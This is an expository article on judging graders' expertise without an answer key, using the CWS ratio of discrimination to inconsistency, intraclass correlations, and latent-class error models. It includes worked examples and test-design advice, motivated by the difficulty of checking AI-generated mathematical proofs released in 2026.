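# Consistency and discrimination as measures of expertise without a gold standard

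## The problem of choosing graders without an answer key

Judges evaluate essays, grant proposals, X-rays and mathematical proofs before other people rely on them, and increasingly they also evaluate text written by language models. If someone knows the correct answers, we can find the good judges by counting mistakes. For cases where nobody does, psychologists and statisticians have developed two ways to infer a judge's skill from the judgments alone. The first checks whether a single judge gives the same verdict when shown the same work again, and different verdicts to different work. The second estimates how often each judge in a group errs, based on who agrees with whom. Because neither method uses an answer key, neither measures correctness directly.

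The mathematical results that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026, produced by an unreleased AI model, are a good example of work that few people can check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) put the total at 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions formal versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reports differ on how many. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the share with a complete Lean certificate as 42%, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of the 372 problems, or about 34%. The two may count different things, or may count on different days, since OpenAI said it would keep adding certificates.

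Either way, more than half of the results depend on somebody reading the papers, many of which run past 100 pages. Errors surfaced quickly, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to turn out correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The same article reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, and that one specialist could not understand the paper on one of their own favourite problems.

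A journal that wanted to hire twenty mathematicians, or run a few language models, to sort the uncertified manuscripts into sound and unsound would have to decide whose verdicts to trust. OpenAI has already faced a small version of this problem. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved a result about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the members "would like to be convinced that it is correct". The reliability of their verdict will depend on how well they can judge such a proof, and nobody has a set of proofs of that length with known verdicts on which to test them.

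### Why the obvious tests fail

A *grader* is a person or a model that scores, ranks or classifies pieces of work, called *items*, which here are manuscripts. A *gold standard* is an answer that people accept as correct and can score a judgment against. Testing a grader is easy when every item has a gold standard. If the grader judges 50 such manuscripts, its accuracy is the proportion of its verdicts that match the accepted answers.

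The uncertified manuscripts have no answer key. The Lean certificates on the other manuscripts come closest to a gold standard, but a certificate establishes only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Leech and colleagues noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. This kind of gap has already mattered once. In September OpenAI had released a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, together with a Lean certificate. Hindustan Times reported that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does capture a real solution, but a human grader would be reading the paper, which the certificate does not verify.

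One could still test graders on the certified manuscripts and assume that their skill carries over to the rest. This seems a reasonable start, but relying on it alone seems risky, because whatever made some proofs hard to formalize may also make them hard to judge.

Asking better experts for the answer key mostly shifts the problem to choosing those experts. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems whose authors already had solutions. Even there, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". A valid proof may look nothing like the authors' own, so a reference solution does not settle whether a different argument works. On the advice of experts, OpenAI's chief scientist thought at one point that six of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. Other mathematicians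 then identified possible holes in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Deciding whether the first reviewers missed a gap or the later ones imagined one takes a further judgment.

Credentials and years of experience are only indirect evidence of expertise, because a person can reach a competent working level and stay there (Hoffman, 2023, *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*).

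### Steady error and scatter

Graders make two kinds of error. *Bias* is the tendency to err in the same direction each time, and *inconsistency* is the tendency to give the same item different grades on different occasions. Without an answer key, bias is much harder to detect than inconsistency.

Suppose a manuscript deserves 60 points out of 100, but nobody knows this. Grader A gives it 70 and, a month later, 70 again, so A has a bias of 10 points and no inconsistency. Grader B gives it 50 and then 70. B's grades average the correct 60, so B has no bias on this manuscript, but B is inconsistent, with each grade 10 points from that average. Grader C gives it 58 and then 74, and is both biased and inconsistent.

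| Grader | First grade | Second grade | Bias | Scatter around own average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | +10 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| C | 58 | 74 | +6 | 8 | 100 |

The last column is what someone with the answer key would compute: subtract 60 from each grade, square the differences and take their average. By that measure the three graders are equally bad. The figure splits exactly into two parts:

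mean squared error = bias² + scatter²

For C this is 36 + 64 = 100. Calculating the 36 requires the correct score, but calculating the 64 requires only C's two grades. So someone without the key can calculate all of B's error, about two thirds of C's and none of A's, and will conclude that A is the best of the three.

A hidden bias does more damage when it varies from item to item than when it is constant. If A adds 10 points to every manuscript, A's ranking is still right, though some manuscripts could wrongly clear a fixed pass mark. But a grader who rewards length will rank a long, invalid proof above a short, valid one, and will make the same mistake when regrading them a month later.

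### The evidence that remains

Repeated grades from a single grader are one source of evidence, because they show whether the grader is consistent. But a grader who gives every manuscript 70 is perfectly consistent and conveys nothing about any of them. The test therefore also needs *discrimination*, which is how much a grader's grades differ between items. Random grades also differ between items, so discrimination is weak evidence without consistency.

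Consistency and discrimination are harder to fake together. Suppose a grader scores four manuscripts at 40, 55, 75 and 90, then grades them again without recognizing them and gives 45, 50, 75 and 85. The first grades span 50 points, and none changes by more than 5 on the second pass. Luck is very unlikely to produce that pattern over a long series of items, so the grader must be responding to something in the manuscripts, though it may not be their mathematical soundness.

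The other source of evidence is the pattern of agreement when several graders judge the same items. Suppose three graders sort 100 manuscripts into valid and flawed. Graders A and B agree on 90 of them, while grader C agrees with each of them on only 60. This suggests that C makes most of the mistakes, provided that A and B do not make the *same* mistakes. If A and B learned the subject from one supervisor, or are two versions of one language model, they may miss the same flaws. C could then be the only grader who catches those flaws, and would look like the worst grader because it disagrees with the other two.

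### Where the two methods come from

Both lines of work are decades old, and the older one began with measuring instruments. An experimenter can often measure the same outcome on several scales and wants to know which is the most sensitive. In *The Comparison of Different Scales of Measurement for Experimental Results* (1943), the statistician William Cochran compared scales by their F-ratio, which is the variation between the things being compared divided by the variation within them. On a scale with a high ratio, the differences between things are large relative to the noise.

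Hillel Einhorn, a psychologist who studied decision-making, applied a related idea to people. In his 1974 article *Expert Judgment*, he set out conditions that an expert's judgments must meet, using medical pathologists as the example. He argued that experts should reproduce their own judgments and agree with one another.

Weiss and Shanteau's *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) kept the requirement of consistency and added discrimination. It left out agreement with other experts, with good reason, since people can agree on a poor answer. Weiss and Shanteau combined the two properties into the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS ratio, which is a grader's discrimination divided by the same grader's inconsistency. They demonstrated the ratio in two studies, where it separated experts from nonexperts by their judgments. They also suggested that it might be used to evaluate "expert-machine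 systems", though such systems in 2003 were far more limited than a language model that marks proofs.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, addresses a common problem in medicine, in which several clinicians assess the same patient and record different answers, and no one can say for certain which is right. Einhorn had treated agreement as a standard that experts ought to meet, but Dawid and Skene used it, along with disagreement, as data. Their latent-class model treats the correct answer for each patient as unknown and estimates it together with every clinician's *error rates*, the probabilities of giving each wrong answer when a particular answer is correct.

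### What a necessary condition can establish

The full title of Einhorn's article includes the phrase "some necessary conditions", and the rest of the subject depends on the word "necessary". A condition is *necessary* for expertise if nobody can be an expert without meeting it, and *sufficient* if everybody who meets it is an expert. Consistency is necessary but far from sufficient. For example, a bathroom scale that shows 64, 71 and 77 kilograms for the same person within a minute is broken, but one that shows 71 three times in a row may be accurate or may be 3 kilograms off.

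Suppose a grader judges 40 proofs twice, calling each one "valid" or "flawed", and changes the verdict on 12. Each proof is in fact either valid or flawed, so exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those 12 proofs is wrong. This shows, without an answer key, that at least 12 of the 80 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 15%. The 56 verdicts on the other 28 proofs could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate is somewhere between 15% and 85%.

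By this calculation, a grader who never changes a verdict could have an error rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, because inconsistency implies a minimum error rate but consistency does not lower the maximum.

The same arithmetic applies to two graders who judge the 40 proofs once each. If they disagree on 12, they made at least 12 mistakes between them, but the count does not show how many each grader made. If they agree on all 40, both could be right on every proof or wrong on every proof. To estimate each grader's error rates, Dawid and Skene's method has to make assumptions about how graders' mistakes are related, and its estimates are only as good as those assumptions. Weiss and Shanteau were similarly modest about their index, offering it as "a partial definition of expertise".

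Even disqualifying a grader requires some care. Discrimination is a fair requirement only when the items differ, since ten equally sound proofs should receive similar grades. With only a few repeated items, a good grader can look inconsistent by chance. A conscientious grader will also change a verdict after spotting a gap on the second reading. The first verdict was still a mistake, so the floor of 15% stands, but attributing the change to carelessness would penalize a grader who was improving.

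The journal with twenty applicants could thus have them grade some manuscripts twice, then drop those who often contradict themselves and those who grade every manuscript alike. One remaining applicant may consistently reward length while another follows the mathematics, and the journal might not be able to tell which is which from their grades alone. It needs other evidence for this, such as a few manuscripts with known errors.

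## Calculating the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency

The CWS ratio divides a grader's discrimination by their inconsistency, but Weiss and Shanteau deliberately left open how to measure the two. For numerical grades, *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) takes both measures from the analysis of variance, a standard technique for splitting variation into parts. Each measure is a *mean square*, a kind of average of squared differences.

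Suppose a grader scores n items, k times each. Average the k grades of each item to get the item means, then average the item means to get the grand mean. The two halves are:

mean square between items = k × Σ(item mean − grand mean)² ÷ (n − 1)

mean square within repeats = Σ(grade − item mean)² ÷ (n × (k − 1))

The first sum has one term per item, and the second has one per grade. With two grades per item, the second formula simplifies to the sum of the squared differences between each item's two grades, divided by 2n.

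The k in the first formula makes the two mean squares comparable. The random variance of an average of k grades is only 1/k that of a single grade, and multiplying by k corrects for this. If a grader's grades don't depend on the items, both mean squares estimate the same random variance, so the ratio should be near 1.

The ratio is the F-ratio from a one-way analysis of variance, with items in place of the usual groups of people, so any statistics program can compute it. Weiss and colleagues, for example, had 20 students do 64 mental arithmetic problems twice at each level of difficulty. Each student's answers at each level went into the program as a table of 64 rows and 2 columns.

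### A worked example

Four graders each mark the same four reports twice, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Grader | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Mean square between items | Mean square within repeats | CWS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 13.33 | 0.50 | 26.7 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 0.46 | 0.125 | 3.7 |
| C | 1, 7 | 5, 9 | 3, 8 | 9, 4 | 3.50 | 12.75 | 0.27 |
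| D | 9, 8 | 7, 6 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 | 13.33 | 0.50 | 26.7 |

A's mean grades for the four reports are 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, and the grand mean is 5.5. The four means lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the grand mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Multiplying by the two repeats gives 40, and dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives a discrimination of 13.33. A's two grades differ by 1 point on every report, so the squared differences add up to 4, and dividing by 2n = 8 gives an inconsistency of 0.5. The ratio is 13.33 ÷ 0.5, or 26.7.

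B changes a grade only once, by one point, but barely distinguishes between the reports. C's mean grades for the reports vary more than B's, from 4 to 7, but C's two grades for the same report differ by 4 to 6 points, which is more than enough to produce that spread by chance.

### Why neither half is enough

Ranking the graders by inconsistency alone would put B ahead of A. It would also put both behind a grader who gives every report a 5, because that grader's inconsistency is zero.

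Some studies of experts have measured only inconsistency. *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 study in which Skånér, Strender and Bring asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure in 45 case descriptions, five of which appeared twice. In 62% of the repeated cases the two estimates were within 10 percentage points, and in 13% they were more than 20 points apart. Whether 10 points is a lot depends on how much a doctor's estimates differ between patients. It is small for a doctor whose estimates run from 5% to 95%, but large for one whose estimates run from 40% to 55%.

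Ranking by discrimination alone fails in the opposite way. If someone picks whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, their grades have a variance of 10, so their mean square between items will be around 10, not far below A's 13.33 and more than twenty times B's 0.46. But their mean square within repeats is also around 10, so the ratio of the two is only around 1.

A ratio alone does not show whether a poor result comes from low discrimination or high inconsistency. Averaging several of a grader's marks for each manuscript might help a journal if the grader separates manuscripts well but is inconsistent, but it will not help if the grader sees no differences between them. It therefore makes sense to report the two mean squares next to the ratio.

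Mellers and colleagues measured consistency and discrimination separately rather than forming a ratio. They asked people which numerical probability they would attach to phrases such as "likely" in statements about world events. They measured consistency by how little the number for a phrase changed from event to event, and by how narrow a range of numbers people considered plausible. They measured discrimination by the gap between the numbers for "almost certain" and "almost impossible". Separate measures show where two groups differ, but someone who wants to rank individuals still has to decide how much of one to trade for the other, whereas the CWS ratio fixes that trade-off in advance.

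### Shifts, stretches and reversals

Grader D's marks are 11 minus A's, so D ranks the reports in the reverse order. D's ratio is still exactly 26.7, the same as A's, even though D is wrong about every report if A is right.

The ratio stays the same if every grade x is replaced by a + bx, where a is any number and b is any nonzero number. Adding a shifts each grade, each item mean and the grand mean by the same amount, so the differences in the formulas do not change. Multiplying by b multiplies every difference by b and every squared difference by b². Both mean squares are therefore multiplied by b², which cancels in the ratio. D is the case a = 11, b = −1.

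Ignoring shifts does no harm if a journal only wants a ranking, since a constant bias doesn't change the order of the manuscripts. Ignoring stretches is useful when graders use the scale differently, but it can also hide how many points a grader's inconsistency amounts to. Suppose another grader gives 5, 5; 5, 9; 9, 9; and 5, 5. These are B's marks with every distance from 5 multiplied by four, and the ratio is again 3.7. But B changed the mark of one report by 1 point, while this grader changed it by 4, which could easily move the report across a pass mark.

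The reversal is the most serious of the three, and it is one example of a wider gap. The formulas don't depend on which report gets which marks. A grader could assign A's four pairs of marks to the reports in any of the 24 possible orders and still get 26.7, as long as each pair stayed together. A grader can therefore get a high ratio from any stable ordering, including one based on an irrelevant feature.

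Weiss and colleagues viewed the same property more favourably. In their second experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from several starting points. The researchers calculated the ratio using only the distance each ball travelled, without information about where the target was or which starting points were farther away. They were impressed that the index could capture anything about performance this way. It presumably did so partly because the golfers were all trying to hit the target and knew roughly how.

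The cancellation works only for linear changes of scale. If A reported the square of each mark (4 and 9 for the first report, 16 and 25 for the second, and so on), the reports would stay in the same order, but the ratio would drop from 26.7 to 23.5. Rounding can also change the ratio. Graders should therefore all use the same scale, even though linear differences in how they use it don't affect the ratio.

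### The intraclass correlation

A CWS ratio has no upper limit, which makes it hard to say how good a ratio of 6 is. The *intraclass correlation* expresses the same information as a proportion. It is the share of the variance in one grader's marks that comes from differences between items. (Researchers also use the name for measures of agreement between different graders, which is a separate matter.)

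We can model each of a grader's marks as the sum of a stable opinion of the item and a random error that is new each time. The intraclass correlation is then V ÷ (V + E), where V is the variance of the stable opinions across items and E is the variance of the errors.

On average, the mean square within repeats equals E and the mean square between items equals E + kV. Dividing the second by the first gives what the CWS ratio should be, apart from chance:

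expected CWS ratio ≈ 1 + k × V ÷ E

The sign is "≈" because the average of a ratio is somewhat higher than the ratio of the averages. If the opinions and errors follow bell curves and each item gets two grades, it is about 11% higher with 20 items and twice as high with four.

To get from an observed ratio F to the intraclass correlation, subtract the mean square within repeats from the mean square between items and divide by k, which estimates V. Putting that estimate into V ÷ (V + E) and simplifying gives:

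intraclass correlation = (F − 1) ÷ (F + k − 1)

For A, the intraclass correlation is 25.7 ÷ 27.7, or 0.93, so about 93% of the variance in A's marks comes from stable differences between the reports. B's figure is 0.57. C's is −0.57, although a share of variance can't be negative. The estimate is negative because C's item means happen to lie closer together than expected from C's own errors, and it is usually treated as zero. For a fixed k, the intraclass correlation always ranks graders in the same order as the CWS ratio.

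The expected CWS ratio rises with k, the number of times a grader grades each item, even if the grader does not improve. Suppose a grader's stable opinions have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 2. The intraclass correlation is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, however many times the grader repeats the task. But the expected CWS ratio is about 5 with two grades per item, 7 with three and 11 with five. The ratio rises because extra repeats average out more of the error in the item means, so the differences between items stand out more clearly.

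Comparing ratios from tests with different numbers of repeats can therefore reverse a ranking. An applicant who marks everything twice and gets a ratio of 6 has an intraclass correlation of 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71, while one who marks everything four times and gets a ratio of 8 has a correlation of 7 ÷ 11 = 0.64. Converting to the intraclass correlation corrects for the number of repeats but not for the choice of items, since a set of manuscripts that differ widely will raise both the ratio and the correlation for almost any grader.

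Psychologists who study judgment through regression use a similar proportion. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a method that predicts one judge's verdicts from the features of each case. The variance of the verdicts splits into a systematic part, which the features predict, and an unsystematic remainder. The paper links this remainder to "occasion noise", the name that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein gave to inconsistency in their book *Noise*. Regression can estimate it without asking anyone to judge a case twice. However, a judge who consistently follows a rule that the regression misses will appear inconsistent, whereas a second grade for the same item would show that the rule is stable.

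### How uncertain one ratio is

The ratios in the worked example are given to at most two decimal places, which is still more precision than a test with four reports can support. If a grader assigned marks at random, the ratio would reach B's 3.7 about one time in eight and fall to C's 0.27 or lower about one time in six, so neither result is strong evidence. Only about one random grader in 240 would reach A's ratio. These figures, like the intervals below, assume that the opinions and errors follow bell curves and that the errors are equally large for every item.

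Under the same assumptions, a table of the F-distribution gives a confidence interval for the ratio that a grader would show if chance played no part, 1 + k × V ÷ E. The table needs two numbers, the *degrees of freedom*, which are the divisors in the two mean squares: n − 1 and n × (k − 1). The procedure is:

lower limit = F ÷ (97.5% point of the F-distribution with n − 1 and n(k − 1) degrees of freedom)

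upper limit = F × (97.5% point with the two degrees of freedom swapped)

Suppose an applicant grades 20 manuscripts twice and gets a ratio of 6. The degrees of freedom are 19 and 20. The table gives 2.48 for that order and 2.51 for the reverse, so the interval runs from 6 ÷ 2.48 = 2.4 to 6 × 2.51 = 15. This corresponds to an intraclass correlation between about 0.42 and 0.88. The applicant is almost certainly responding to something in the manuscripts, but their consistency could be mediocre or very good. With 100 manuscripts, the interval would narrow to about 4.0 to 8.9.

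For A, with four reports, the interval is 2.7 to about 400.

Weiss and colleagues gave students a longer test. One of their weakest students had ratios of 1.24, 1.00, 1.66, 2.44, 1.15 and 1.00 on the six types of problem. With 64 problems and two answers to each, someone whose answers were unrelated to the problems would get a ratio above roughly 1.5 only one time in twenty. So the student did measurably better than chance on only two of the six types. One of the strongest students had ratios from 3.16, on products of two-digit numbers, to 41.05, on sums of a two-digit and a three-digit number.

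Because the ratios vary so widely, the method of averaging matters. A plain mean gives the strong student 19.7, with more than a third of the total coming from the single value of 41.05. Weiss and colleagues instead took the square root of each ratio, averaged the roots and squared the result, which gives 17.8. The mean squares are in squared units, and taking roots first returns the averaging to the units of the original answers.

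Squaring also makes the ratio sensitive to accidents. If A meant to type 9 for the second grade of report 4 but typed 0, A's ratio would fall from 26.7 to 0.65. An analyst should look at the raw pairs of grades before dismissing anyone. Weiss and colleagues note that the index can also be built from absolute differences, which give large errors less weight. For example, dividing the average distance between a grader's item means by the average distance between the two grades of an item gives A and D 3.3 each, B 2.3 and C 0.33, the same order as before. However, the F-table does not apply to these numbers, and the typing error would still lower A's ratio to 0.76.

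### Comparing two graders

Two graders can be compared by testing the quotient of their ratios, which is better than the crude test of checking whether their intervals overlap. Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to experts, because it also arises in Cochran's comparison of measuring scales. Schumann and Bradley (1957), in *The Comparison of the Sensitivities of Similar Experiments*, derived how the quotient of two F-ratios varies by chance. They also published a table for testing at the 5% level whether one experiment is more sensitive than another, mostly for pairs of experiments with the same degrees of freedom.

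A simpler method works for large samples because the logarithm of the quotient then roughly follows a bell curve, as Dar derived in 1962. For two graders who each mark 20 items twice, this approximation implies that one ratio must be about three times the other to pass the test. A grader with a ratio of 12 would therefore not be demonstrably better than one with a ratio of 6.

Schumann and Bradley's test assumes that the two experiments are independent, as when two applicants grade different manuscripts drawn at random from the same pile. It does not quite suit the more sensible arrangement in which both applicants grade the same manuscripts, because a few unusually good and bad ones will raise both applicants' ratios. In *Comparison of the sensitivities of similar independent and non-independent experiments*, Schoeman and Schumann (1969) derived and tabulated the exact distribution for this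 case, in which different methods measure the same units and the results are therefore correlated.

Under the bell-curve assumptions, the test for independent experiments is conservative when graders share items, because luck in the choice of items affects both graders and partly cancels in the quotient. A test that accounted for this could detect smaller differences, but only to a limited extent, because each grader's random errors remain. Even if two graders' item means were perfectly correlated across 20 items, one ratio would have to be about 2.1 times the other to count as different, so 12 against 6 would narrowly fail here too.

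Resampling avoids both the special tables and the bell curves. The version that fits this problem is the *bootstrap*, which, as the University of Washington course text *Chapter 26 Nonparametric Tests* explains, creates artificial data sets by sampling from the observed data with replacement. For two graders and 20 shared items, the steps are:

1. Draw 20 items at random from the 20, allowing repeats, so that some items appear twice or more and others drop out.
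2. For each item drawn, take all the grades that both graders gave it.
3. Compute both CWS ratios and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and note the range that contains the middle 95% of the quotients.

If the range excludes 1, the graders probably differ. The draw must pick whole items, because picking single grades would break up the pairs used to measure inconsistency. Keeping both graders' grades for an item together preserves the correlation between them. The method needs a fair number of items, because it can only resample the existing ones. With four reports it would be useless for B, who changed the grade on only one. That report would be missing from nearly a third of the artificial data sets, and in those B's inconsistency would be zero.

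### When a grader never changes a mark

Inconsistency can also be zero in the real data, particularly with short tests and coarse scales, and the CWS ratio then requires division by zero. If a grader gives 2, 2; 4, 4; 6, 6; and 8, 8, the ratio can be called infinite, and the intraclass correlation is 1. If a grader gives every report a 5, discrimination and inconsistency are both zero, and neither measure has a value. A program that prints the same error message for both graders hides the fact that only the first discriminates between reports. The mean square between items distinguishes them because it is positive for the first grader and zero for the second.

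An applicant with an infinite ratio should not automatically rank first. A grader who would change 14% of all marks on a second reading still has a 5% chance of changing none in a 20-item test. From such a result, the journal can conclude that the applicant's rate of changes is probably below 14%, but it cannot tell how large the changes would be.

Adding a small constant to the denominator makes the ratio finite, but not very meaningful. It would rank graders who repeat their marks exactly only by how widely they spread them, so a grader could move up by using more of the scale. Using more items or a scale with finer steps would be better. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, a grader whose opinion drifts from 6.6 to 7.4 gives a 7 both times.

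### Grades that are categories

Many verdicts are categories, which cannot be averaged. A journal might, for example, ask its graders to call each manuscript "valid", "repairable" or "flawed". *Using nominal data to examine information integration* (Weiss, 2010) develops an analysis of variance for such data that compares answers in pairs. Each pair adds 1 to the variation if the answers differ, whatever they are, and 0 if they match. Proportions of matches then replace the mean squares.

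A simplified version works for repeated grading. Suppose a grader classifies six manuscripts twice, with V for valid, R for repairable and F for flawed:

V, V; V, V; R, R; R, F; F, F; F, F

One of the six manuscripts received two different labels, so the mismatch rate within manuscripts is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. The labels differ in 46 of the 60 possible pairs from different manuscripts, a rate of 0.77. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 4.6.

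Weiss uses a randomization test because the F-table does not apply to this ratio. The test shuffles the observed answers many times and counts how often the shuffled answers produce a ratio at least as high. This example is small enough to count every arrangement of the twelve labels across the twelve places. One arrangement in 77 reaches 4.6 and none exceeds it, so the grader is very probably responding to something in the manuscripts.

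The categorical version shares most of the ordinary ratio's properties, including its weaknesses. For example, a grader who swapped "valid" and "flawed" throughout would also score 4.6. Unlike the ordinary ratio, it also treats a change from "valid" to "repairable" the same as a change from "valid" to "flawed". If the categories have a natural order, one can number them 0, 1 and 2 and use the ordinary formula, but this assumes that the two steps are equally large.

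Free-text judgments need to be sorted by meaning before they are compared. In a study of how people would react to a terrorist threat, Weiss let participants type their own answers, so two people could say the same thing in different words. To avoid counting such answers as mismatches, graduate students first grouped the answers by what the writers seemed to mean. Graders' written comments on manuscripts present the same problem, and sorting them this way adds more human judgment to the measurement.

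## Designing a repeated grading test

A journal that wants to calculate CWS ratios for its twenty applicants has to choose the manuscripts, how often and how far apart to repeat them, and what kind of grade to ask for. Any of these choices can affect the ratios more than the differences in skill the journal hopes to find.

### Choosing the items

All applicants should grade the same items, because the ratio depends on how much the items differ as well as on who grades them. With two grades per item, the expected ratio is about 1 + 2V ÷ E, where V is the variance of a grader's stable opinions and E is the variance of the random errors. Suppose an applicant's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the applicant's stable opinions of the manuscripts also have a standard deviation of 1, the expected ratio is about 3. On a more varied set, where the opinions have a standard deviation of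 2, V is 4 and the expected ratio rises to about 9, even though the applicant is no more skilled.

The heart failure study by Skånér and colleagues contains an extreme example. Herowati, Ciptomulyono and colleagues (2017), in *Expertise-based ranking of experts*, reprint the probabilities that one doctor gave to the five repeated patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 |
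|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 96 | 18 | 94 | 95 | 25 |
| Second estimate | 96 | 12 | 91 | 98 | 27 |

The ratio is 580. Nearly all of it comes from the gap between the three patients the doctor thought almost certain to have heart failure and the two the doctor thought unlikely to have it. For the three likely patients alone, the ratio is 3.2, and someone who assigned numbers at random would score at least that high almost one time in five. The doctor may be excellent, but these five patients mostly test whether a doctor can tell very sick people from fairly healthy ones.

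Easy contrasts also hide differences between graders. Suppose half the manuscripts are hopeless and half are respectable, with average quality 6 points apart, and quality within each half has a standard deviation of 1. Grader X sees all these differences, while grader Y sees only which half a manuscript belongs to. Both make random errors with a standard deviation of 1. X's opinions have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10 and Y's have a variance of 9, so their expected ratios are 21 and 19, too close for any test of reasonable length to tell apart. If the journal removes the hopeless half, the expected ratios become 3 and 1.

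The test set should require the distinctions that graders have to make in their real work. The simplest way to build one is to draw at random from the manuscripts waiting for review, but if only one in ten has a serious flaw, a set of 30 will contain about three flawed ones. The journal could deliberately include more flawed manuscripts, but the ratios would then no longer describe performance on its usual submissions.

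### How many repeats

An applicant will grade only so many manuscripts, so extra repeats usually mean fewer different items. The standard large-sample formula for the uncertainty of an intraclass correlation gives a rule for dividing up a fixed number of grades:

best number of grades per item ≈ 1 + 1 ÷ intraclass correlation

For a grader with an intraclass correlation of 0.67, the best number of grades per item is 2.5. With 120 grades in total, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.07 for either 60 items graded twice or 40 graded three times, and about 0.09 for 20 items graded six times. For a very noisy grader with a correlation of 0.2, six grades per item would be best, but the journal doesn't need a precise estimate for an applicant it will reject. Since each extra repeat also gives applicants another chance to recognize the item, two grades per item seems the sensible default.

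A test doesn't have to repeat every item. Skånér's study repeated only five of its 45 patients, without the doctors' knowledge. Herowati and colleagues count it as a drawback that a doctor makes 50 judgments to supply the ten in the table. The other 40 can still help estimate V, though. The variance of a doctor's single judgments estimates V + E, so an analyst can subtract the E found from the repeated patients to get V. But five pairs give a poor estimate of E. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate, compared with 0.6 to 2.1 times for twenty pairs.

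To monitor people who label which of two AI responses is better, one can pay an expert to check their work or pay them to repeat it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares these methods. Repetition gave better monitoring over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when the average preference was close to an even split. An expert may disagree with an annotator about such a pair only because their tastes differ, but a difference in taste can't explain why annotators contradict themselves. This argument assumes that careful annotators seldom change their minds.

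### How far apart

An applicant who grades a manuscript again after ten minutes may repeat the first grade from memory. After a year, the grade may change because the applicant has learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied this kind of learning by having people label the same texts before and after the main phase of an annotation project.

Studies of data labelling offer some guidance on how long to wait before repeating items, although most don't check whether labellers agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported self-agreement. Fifteen of these did not give enough information to work out the interval between the first and second labelling. Most of the others repeated the items in the same session, and the rest waited between a few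 minutes and a year.

Only two of the papers looked at the effect of the interval between repetitions. Li and colleagues (2010) compared gaps of one week, two weeks and one month in a task of matching words to their translations, and found that self-agreement fell steadily as the gap grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared gaps from a few minutes to a few days for ratings on a scale, and also found more inconsistency after longer gaps. Either fading memory or drifting opinions could produce this decline.

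Because of these results, Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks in their own experiment, where 16 crowdworkers classified 50 texts for each of four tasks. In another study, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 bilingual annotators whether 96 texts were hateful, then asked them again two to eight weeks later. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) followed an instructor and four undergraduates who rescored the same student answers. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on one expert who three times divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels.

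Some results are percentages and others are kappas. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for grades that are close but not identical.

| Study | Task | Interval | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Four kinds of text classification | 2 weeks | 74.2% overall; 69.2% to 80.5% by task |
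| Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | Hateful or not | 2 to 8 weeks | 74.5% (kappa 0.49) |
| *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* | Scoring statistics answers | About 10 weeks | Weighted kappa 0.82 for the instructor, mostly lower for the undergraduates |
| Shvets | Segmenting and labelling myths | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.47 to 0.73 for boundaries, 0.17 to 0.29 for labels |

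The first figure is probably lower than it would be for ordinary texts, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Their 16 crowdworkers' self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items each, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so ranking the crowdworkers by self-agreement would largely reflect chance.

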